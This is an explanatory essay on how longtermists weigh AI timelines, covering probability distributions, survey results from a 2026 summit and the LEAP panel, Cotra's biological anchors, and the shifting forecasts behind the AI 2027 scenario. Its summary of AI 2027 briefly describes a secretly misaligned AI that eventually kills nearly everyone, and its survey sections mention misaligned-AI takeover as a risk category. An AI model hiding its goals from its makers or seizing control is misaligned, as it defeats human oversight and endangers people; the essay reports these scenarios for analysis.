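# What longtermists believe about AI timelines, and how those beliefs set their priorities

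## Longtermism, AI timelines and how the two connect

Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of future generations, including people who may live thousands or millions of years from now, ought to be a key moral priority of our time. Yet longtermists devote most of their money and work to events they expect within a few decades at most. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander observed that the average pandemic project backed by the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund, two charitable funds devoted to the long-term future, aimed at pandemics in the next 10 or 30 years. The average nuclear project had a similar horizon. Alexander offered this as an impression, without a tally of grants, but William MacAskill, the philosopher who coined the word "longtermism", replied to him at length and did not contest it. MacAskill also guessed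 that the typical person working on such dangers attributes the large majority of the risk to AI. If so, longtermists' priorities depend heavily on when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

### The view and the people around it

MacAskill distinguishes longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is *a* key moral priority, from strong longtermism, the view that it is *the* key moral priority. He prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident in it and thinks the strong version recommends the same actions most of the time, at least at present levels of spending. Academic philosophers define strong longtermism more strictly. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, as Thornley summarizes it, argues that nothing about what we do now matters more than how it affects the far future.

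Not everyone who acts on these worries is a longtermist. Philosophers such as MacAskill, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue for longtermism in print. Effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, are divided on it. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found two camps among them over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most. Many people whose job is to prevent disasters on the scale of extinction, such as AI safety researchers and biosecurity specialists, don't need a view about the distant future to care about their work, because a disaster in 2035 would kill them and their children.

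A reader asked the survey team why AI risk should be treated as a longtermist cause. The team replied that respondents who rated AI safety highly also wanted a much larger share of resources to go to longtermist causes. The two concerns therefore tend to go together, but a person can hold either without the other, so findings about AI safety staff don't automatically apply to longtermists.

### Why concern for the far future leads back to the present

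Ord's book *The Precipice* defines an existential risk as one "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious case. *What is existential security* lists two others under this definition, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. Philosophers still argue over the wording, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs definitions based on lost potential against those based on lost expected value.

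The standard argument, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) call it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, resolves most of the puzzle about short horizons. According to this argument, new technologies, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI, have raised existential risk to a worrying level, and society could lower it by known measures such as technical safety research and pandemic preparation. Extinction would also be a vast loss, since a typical low estimate of the number of future lives is ten thousand trillion. Greaves and Tarsney place about 100 million of these in the next hundred years. That figure looks too small, since more than 100 million people are born every year. Ten billion is closer, but the argument still holds because the coming century would contain only one in a million future lives. On the low estimate, cutting extinction risk by one part in a million would save ten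 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive.

Working on the year 3000 directly is difficult because hardly anyone can foresee how an action today will affect it. Both the world and one's own effect on it get harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Extinction is the exception because it is permanent, so preventing it in 2035 would still have an effect in the year 3000. Greaves and Tarsney also consider other ways to improve the far future, such as faster growth, space settlement, better moral values, or investing money to give away later, but find the case for these more speculative.

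Minimal longtermism is the view that key decision-makers should direct significantly more resources to reducing the risks from dangerous technologies, while expansive longtermism holds that the far future determines what nearly everyone should do in nearly every choice they make. The standard argument for longtermism supports only the minimal view, which is compatible with spending less than 2% of the world's output on these risks and then stopping.

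For someone persuaded by this, the important dates are those of the dangers. Many longtermists also accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. If AI is the main peril, its arrival date determines how long humanity has to prepare.

### How to read a timeline

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated threshold. People often give a single year, but *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that the estimate should be a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many years, because the evidence is not enough to determine the date. Here is an invented example for a forecaster writing at the end of 2026.

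| Period | Chance AI arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 10% | 16% |
| 2029 | 12% | 28% |
| 2030 | 9% | 37% |
| 2031 | 7% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% | 80% |
| 2051–2075 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2075, or never | 10% | 100% |

The same forecast gives 2029 as the single most likely year (the mode) and 2032 as the year by which the chance reaches 50% (the median). Its 80% interval runs from 2028, when the cumulative chance passes 10%, to 2075, when it reaches 90%.

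The mode and median are so far apart because the distribution has a long right tail. AI cannot arrive before the present, but it could be delayed for generations. This forecaster puts 30% of the probability after 2040, which leaves less for the early years, so the cumulative probability rises more slowly. If we removed everything after 2040 and scaled the rest up to 100%, the mode would stay at 2029, but the median would drop to 2030 and the interval would end before 2040.

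Real forecasts have this shape. Ord's main example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. As Ord reproduced it in March 2026, this forecast had its mode in 2028, its median in 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by his most likely year. Ord remarks that academics may hope people hear a named year as a median, but most people hear it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

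Ord also thinks that a substantial part of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability curve, and the table supports this. One person can truthfully say that there is a better than one in four chance of AI within three years, and another that it will probably take more than five. The first has in mind how much it would matter if AI came early, while the second is giving plain odds.

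### Different years for different thresholds

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most tasks, but writers draw the line in different places. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. Two months before these claims, Ord said in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that transformative AI was likely a decade away.

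These statements can all be true, because a system could match people at most tasks some years before AI became transformative, meaning powerful enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples of that threshold are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were at odds with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

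Suppose two people both expect AI to replace programmers in 2029, replace most office workers in 2034 and double the pace of science in 2040. If one calls the first of these AGI and the other calls the last one AGI, their dates for AGI will be eleven years apart only because they define the term differently.

Some forecasters avoid this confusion by giving a separate date for each threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives a date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median for that was mid-2028. The group has a separate forecast for AI that equals top experts across the board.

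Ord still thinks AGI is a useful idea. He compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see from the valley and use to plan their route, though they could not say at which step they entered it. For planning, he prefers the threshold of transformative AI, because projects that come to fruition after that point are likely to be seriously disrupted.

### From a date to a decision

A timeline does not settle what anyone should do. For that one also needs to know what is at stake if AI arrives at a given date, and how far one's own effort would change the outcome if it did. Put together:

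expected good of a plan = the sum, over all dates, of (chance that AI arrives then) × (what is at stake then) × (difference the plan makes then)

The best plan is the one with the largest total. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) uses "leverage" for a strategy's expected impact if a given date turns out to be right. This covers the last two terms but not the probability of the date.

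Longtermism does less in this sum than one might expect. A future of ten thousand trillion lives makes the stakes enormous whenever AI comes, so it multiplies every date alike and drops out of a comparison between early and late. It bears on whether to work on AI at all instead of, say, buying malaria nets. It has much less to do with whether to prepare for 2029 or 2045, unless the date itself changes how good the surviving future would be, as MacAskill and Taylor think it does. (Someone who cares only about people alive today has some reason to lean early, because fewer of them will still be around in 2045.)

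Preparing for a less likely scenario can do more expected good than preparing for a likelier one if each extra person makes a big enough difference. Imagine a charity that sees a 20% chance of AI by the end of 2029 and an 80% chance of AI later. Five of its ten researchers prepare for early arrival and five for late arrival, and each group's work is useless in the other case. If AI comes early, few other people will have prepared, so one extra researcher preparing for that case would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If it comes late, governments and large companies will have joined in, and one extra researcher would cut the chance by only 0.005 points. Weighted by probability, an extra researcher would cut the chance by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 points on the early work and 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 points on the late work.

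Early arrival is a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work on it has ten times the leverage, so its expected benefit is two and a half times as high and staff should move to it. They should not all move, because each additional person adds less than the one before. If every doubling of the staff on one side brings the same further benefit, the best split has about seven of the ten working on the early case, even though the charity considers it unlikely. Someone can therefore work full-time on preparing for AI in 2029 without expecting it to arrive then. This result depends on the gap in leverage. If the gap were below four to one, the charity should shift towards the late case.

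Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, does a similar calculation for a career choice in *Timelines to what?* (2026). Someone can start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree and be 40% more effective in each year afterwards. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options are equally good, because seven years at normal effectiveness equal five years at 1.4 times that. Levin then replaces the single date with a spread of dates for the most important decisions, placing 15% of the weight before 2029, and the degree becomes the better option. Finally, he counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. This raises the share of the weight before 2029 from 15% to about 44%, and starting the job immediately becomes better. The result in this example therefore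 depends on the multipliers, which Levin admits may be "totally wrong".

The date also affects which work is worth doing. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, MacAskill and Taylor see the most value in detailed plans that rely on existing techniques. If that happens in 2035 or 2045, there is time to benefit from outreach to high-school students and from support for politicians running for state office, who may later hold more influential posts. Some projects are useful either way, because researchers who prepare for early AI can turn to other problems if it comes late. But some work for a late arrival has to begin before the early dates have passed. A community of AI safety researchers in China, one of MacAskill and Taylor's examples, would probably take a long time to build, so anyone who wants it in place by 2040 has a reason to start now.

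## What people working on existential risk say in surveys

Most leaders in existential-risk work expect AGI in the first half of the 2030s, judging by a survey of people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The summit is a small, invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers collected answers in February 2026, and 59 respondents agreed to make theirs public. The questions covered when AGI will arrive, the risk of catastrophe and where the field should put its resources, but not longtermism, so some respondents may not be longtermists.

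### Dates and risks

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counts once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer has installed them. Because the definition includes physical work, several respondents gave later dates than they would have for desk jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone, and expected robots to be the bottleneck.

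Each person gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, the earliest 2027 and the latest 2045. About 22% of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, and 73% did so by 2035. Forty-eight people also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance, and their median answer was 2030.

Their estimates of the danger varied much more. Asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, respondents gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more. Respondents had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might still leave a good future. Another took disempowerment to mean that few or none of our values survive. The organisers acknowledged that people losing control of the world need not be an existential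 catastrophe if their values survive, so the 25% probably overstates existential risk in the strict sense.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, which means that a linear relationship with the dates accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Going by the spread of the answers, each additional year until someone expected AGI went with a risk estimate very roughly one and a half percentage points lower. Even that may be partly chance, because with 59 people the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

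There are at least two ways to explain a link between expecting AI sooner and thinking it riskier. If AI arrives early, there is less time to prepare, which would make the risk higher. But someone who is impressed by how fast AI is improving may for that reason expect it both to arrive soon and to be hard to control, without the early date itself adding to their estimate of the risk.

### Agreement is not certainty

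The middle half of the 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036. This narrow range shows only that the attendees agreed with one another; each could still have been very uncertain. If all 59 had adopted the invented forecast tabulated in the previous section, with its median of 2032 and its 80% interval from 2028 to 2075, they would all have answered 2032. Each would still have thought there was a one in ten chance that AGI comes after 2075 or never.

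Readers of the results argued about whether the survey understated the uncertainty. One said it did, pointing out that in January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence was 168 years wide. Another replied that a distribution of one person's beliefs is different in kind from a collection of many people's medians.

A typical respondent's 25% date was about three years before their 50% date, which gives a limited indication of how uncertain individuals were. The gap between the 50% and 75% dates would presumably be longer, because most forecasts have a long right tail, but the organisers didn't ask for a 75% date.

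*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a much larger survey of 339 experts, attributed about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Summit attendees are a more like-minded group, so individual uncertainty probably accounts for more than half of the variation in their forecasts.

The 73% figure is the share of respondents who gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, so it doesn't mean that the group put the chance at 73%. From this figure alone, the group's average probability could be as low as about 37% (0.73 × 0.5), if those respondents all gave exactly 50% and everyone else gave zero. It could be as high as about 87%, if they were all certain and everyone else was just short of 50%.

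### What the attendees wanted done

The organisers asked whether the community working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest average, +0.78, went to AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Better-futures work, which aims to make the future more valuable if humanity survives, averaged +0.51.

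Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, scored an average of −0.14, where a negative score means spending less on the risk. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards spending less, and their answers account for almost all of the negative average.

This is the clearest sign in the survey that people's AGI timelines are correlated with their priorities. It fits the earlier argument that an extra researcher has less leverage if AGI comes late, but the organisers did not ask respondents for their reasons. In memos for the meeting, attendees also disagreed about how well alignment work is going, and someone who thinks it is going well might want to move money elsewhere regardless of when they expect AGI.

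Respondents could also pick up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. One respondent wanted to lay the groundwork now for a strong response from society if a serious but survivable AI accident happens. Memo writers similarly proposed crisis plans and exercises for life after AGI, and broadly agreed that being ready for several futures matters more than predicting which one arrives.

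### Whose views these are

Several readers doubted that the survey captured what leaders in the field think. One critic called the process an echo chamber, in which the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by the most prominent proponents of those ideas, and then poll them. Several widely read memos had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority, and it then topped the poll. The critic guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

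The organiser who replied accepted that the group was selected in this way but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and memos on the dangers of well-aligned AI did well. Many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos, but the organiser did not have full data on the timing, so it is unclear how much the reading list shaped the answers.

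Another critic named five groups with distinct views, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented at the meeting. The critic was more troubled by the meeting's size, because averaging so many people's views mixes the few who set the field's direction with the many who follow it.

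Selection affects the dates too. Someone who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to build a career around it, and so is rarely invited to take these surveys. That makes the median date earlier and the spread narrower than they would be among experts at large. It may also have weakened the correlation between early dates and high risk, because people who give late dates and low risk estimates would strengthen it but are underrepresented.

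Critics also found the question about resources ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. Others may have wanted the whole field to grow. If the budget is fixed, a score of −0.14 for misaligned AI could come from people who consider it extremely important but already well funded. One respondent reported answering mainly by which problems seemed most neglected. The order of the scores is therefore a safer guide than whether a score falls just above or below zero. The ambiguity doesn't explain the split by expected date, unless people who expected late dates also read the question differently.

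### The wider effective-altruism community

Effective altruists at large divide their attention more evenly among causes. In the 2024 EA Survey, which drew about 1,850 responses on causes, AI risk tied for first place with global health and poverty. AI was a top priority for 35% of respondents, and global health for 30%. Global health had dominated the early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* When respondents divided up the movement's resources, they gave on average about 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to causes that help people in the near term, and 24% to animals. The most engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged.

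The average answer was neutral on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, with the two camps described earlier on either side. Between 2022 and 2024, agreement fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, while the priority given to AI rose. Stronger belief in the importance of the far future is therefore unlikely to explain AI's higher priority.

Researchers disagree about how warmly the most active effective altruists feel about longtermism. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found them lukewarm, but a critic disagreed, citing data from a broader survey. The survey team attributed the difference to sampling. They had recruited only people who spent more than five hours a week on a specific cause, whereas the broader sample included people still deciding what to work on. That explanation fits poorly with the EA Survey, where more engaged respondents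 showed more support for longtermist causes. It could still be right if the team happened to recruit many people working on causes such as animal welfare.

Leaders of the movement's organisations are more focused on existential risk than its members. In August 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to a leaders' meeting said how the movement should divide its resources over the next five years. On average they gave 47% to reducing existential risk from AI, 12% to pandemics and 7% to other existential risks. Improving the long-term future in other ways got 9%, so the interest in better futures at the 2026 Summit builds on limited earlier support. The leaders' judgements were not independent, since they rated their organisations' deference to the priorities of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at 4.4 on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference).

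In September 2025 the movement's online forum ran a poll on a version of strong longtermism, asking whether consequences in the far future should matter most in our choices. The poll's host guessed that MacAskill himself would be only about 10% of the way towards full agreement.

The most common complaint in the comments was that nobody can tell whether an action today will help or harm people thousands of years from now. One participant thought that even the first Christian missionaries had most of their impact before the year 200, because they only brought forward changes that would have happened anyway within a century or so. Extinction is harder to fit into this picture because it is permanent. Others compared strong longtermism to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. A defender replied that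 the probabilities are no smaller than those that lead people to wear seat belts. The same defender conceded that the future may hold fewer people than longtermists assume, citing a median forecast of 500 billion humans from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That is one twenty-thousandth of the ten thousand trillion lives in the standard argument.

### What sets longtermists apart

The sceptics on the forum doubted that anyone can reliably help future people, but few denied that those people matter. *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, presents a questionnaire that covers both attitudes. Its seven statements deal with consideration for future generations, responsibility towards them, and efficacy, which is the belief that present actions can make their lives better. The psychologists count someone as a longtermist only if they accept all three, for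 the distant future as well as the near one. A person who cares deeply about the year 3000 but thinks we can't affect it would not qualify.

Across six studies with 4,878 participants, people who scored high worried more about threats such as nuclear war and uncontrolled AI, and were more likely to think that human extinction would be bad. They were also more hopeful that people can deal with these threats. They gave more support to policies that protect future generations, and their scores predicted intentions such as donating to causes that benefit the future or changing career.

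The scale also distinguished people who call themselves longtermists from people who don't. This is not very surprising, because one of the seven statements is almost word for word MacAskill's definition of longtermism. The participants were members of the public, and many of the outcomes were intentions rather than actions, so the studies cannot show how professionals spend money or whether longtermists expect AI sooner than others do.

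### AI researchers in 2023

The Summit's dates are unusual compared with forecasts from outside the movement. In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and asked about full automation in two ways. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the change in wording moved the answer by 69 years.

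After the Summit results appeared, two readers disagreed about why the researchers' dates were so much later and more scattered. Half of the researchers' 50% dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. One reader credited the Summit's more practical threshold of 90% of jobs instead of all of them. The other thought the main reason was that the organisers had asked different people. Wording can matter enormously, since the researchers' date was 2047 with one wording and 2116 with another. But the Summit's definition closely resembles the question about occupations, which produced the later date, so the choice of people must account for a good part of the difference.

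The researchers were also less worried. Their median probability for an outcome as bad as human extinction was about 5%, compared with the Summit's 25%, although the Summit's figure also covers disempowerment.

These answers are now dated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites medians of 2060 and 2061 from surveys of AI researchers and warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold, because the technology and opinions about it have changed quickly.

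### The LEAP panel in 2026

The best recent comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the project behind the 339-expert report. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it in *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year survey in which AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public repeatedly give probabilities. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

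*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a strong professional (one at the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

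It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. It is the median only for the 80% of cases in which the panel recognises AGI this century. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the even-odds date in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

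| Group and date of survey | What AI must be able to do | Chance by year |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Automate over 90% of roles, including physical ones | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Take over every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
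| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Beat strong professionals in every desk job, in the view of most of the panel | about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

The Summit and LEAP surveys took place within three months of each other, but the dates to which their respondents gave even odds are more than twenty years apart. Differences in definition cannot explain much of this gap. LEAP's threshold is harder to meet in some ways, because it covers every desk occupation and sets a high standard, but it leaves out the physical work that Summit attendees expected to cause delay.

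In LEAP's next wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related disaster will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

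The LEAP responses are better evidence that people connect speed with danger than the Summit's correlation of −0.25, because the same people imagined both speeds. The Summit figure compares different people, who disagree about many things besides dates. In LEAP, both optimists and pessimists explained that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

The experts also shared some of the Summit attendees' worry about power. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today.

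### A disputed LEAP question

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had matched the slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The average expert answered 23% for rapid. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the experts had estimated a share of panelists, not a probability.

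A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The forecaster's correct answer to the institute's question would then be the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid", which is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Many panelists probably never did this calculation, so nobody can now tell whether the 23% is their probability of rapid progress or their prediction of the share of the panel that would choose it. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it.

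The institute corrected its wording after the criticism but defended the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but it can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. It also said that other evidence supported its main findings. Both points are fair, but the institute could have avoided the problem by also asking directly about rapid progress.

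Another objection was that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A critic thought this might lead panelists to make faster forecasts than they would have made unprompted. A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute replied that most of the abilities in the slow scenario seemed close to what AI could already do in 2025.

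A milder version of the first problem affects the AGI date. The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later year than the one in which they expect AGI to arrive. This might explain a few years of the gap with the Summit, but it is unlikely to explain twenty.

### Which group has been closer

Recent events favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only slightly. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had also underestimated it.

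LEAP's own forecasts show the same thing on a small scale. In spring 2026 the institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures this, counting a task's length as the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

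A poor record over 18 months does not prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong, since progress could stall later. But between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's members raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040. They rated that impact on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for the superforecasters, whose group had the largest error in Todd's comparison, rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do.

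## How the dates of AI 2027's authors and other forecasters have moved

Since 2020, the forecasters whom people in existential-risk work rely on most have brought their dates for advanced AI forward by decades, though not steadily. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates several years later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. These forecasts don't depend on any view about the far future, but longtermists use them to decide how much time a plan can take.

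### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model. People call it the biological anchors report because Cotra used biology to guess how much computation the training would take.

The lowest of Cotra's six anchors is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations (roughly 10^15 a second for about a billion seconds, or some 30 years). The highest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations. Of the four in between, one is based on the size of the human genome. The other three assume an artificial neural network comparable to the brain and differ in how long the model must run before it gets feedback on its performance. Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to the middle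 of these three, and left 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The second step turns this into a date. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when a project can buy more computation than is needed to train it.

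Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training needs ten billion times more computation than anyone can buy in 2025, a gap of about 33 doublings. If the requirement and the price of computation each halve every two and a half years and spending doubles every two, the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes around 2050. Cotra could get a usable answer from such uncertain inputs because the highest and lowest anchors, which differ by a factor of 10^17, are only about 43 years apart at this rate.

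Cotra estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Kokotajlo has recalled changing each parameter in the same spreadsheet to a value that seemed more correct to him and getting a median of about 2030. A critic could fairly object that the model mostly organises its users' existing opinions if one user can get 2030 from it and another 2050.

In August 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research might need less training and now seemed enough to bring about the other advances. In late 2023 Cotra's median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was about 2036. By January 2026 Cotra was giving a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated within that year, and a 5% chance that AI would beat top human experts across the board.

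### Why the scenario was called AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. Coding becomes fully automatic early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, with a Chinese rival close behind. In the "race" ending, the company continues with an AI that is secretly misaligned, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to build a more transparent system, and a small group of people keeps control.

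When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Both defined AGI as AI that equals top human experts across the board. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the group began drafting in January 2024. The group wanted the story to represent Kokotajlo's view because they preferred one person's judgement to a compromise. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was nearly final, and Lifland has said rewriting it would have been a lot of work. Co-author Scott Alexander acknowledged the change in the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

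The authors also had a better reason than convenience for setting the story earlier than their median forecast. At publication, they still considered 2027 the most likely single year, and a story without unexpected delays will naturally be faster than the median. Someone planning a kitchen renovation might list steps that take four months and still tell the family to expect six.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

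Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026) traces the two main authors' median forecasts back to well before the AI 2027 scenario.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
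| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

(The two earliest figures are rough, because Lifland inferred them from the chance Kokotajlo gave to AI by 2040. The April 2026 row subtracts the year and a half by which the authors said their dates had moved.)

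These forecasts are not independent. Lifland attributes one move, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had just published Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. When several of these forecasters move together, their moves are weaker evidence than the same number of independent moves would be.

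### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

The dates moved later in 2025 partly because the model behind them had faults. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, published with the scenario, predicted when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete.

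In June 2025 the pseudonymous forum writer titotal published a long technical critique of the model. It mainly challenged the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, which the model gave substantial weight. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whatever its length today.

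This makes the forecast depend strangely little on how capable AI actually is. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks of about four working years takes 15 doublings, or 40 months under this assumption. An AI limited to one-minute tasks would need four more doublings, but these would add less than four months because the final doublings are so short. If every doubling took the same time, they would add 20 months. titotal argued that the authors had given little evidence for the curve, that it fitted the historical data badly, and that a graph they had shared publicly did not match their model's calculations.

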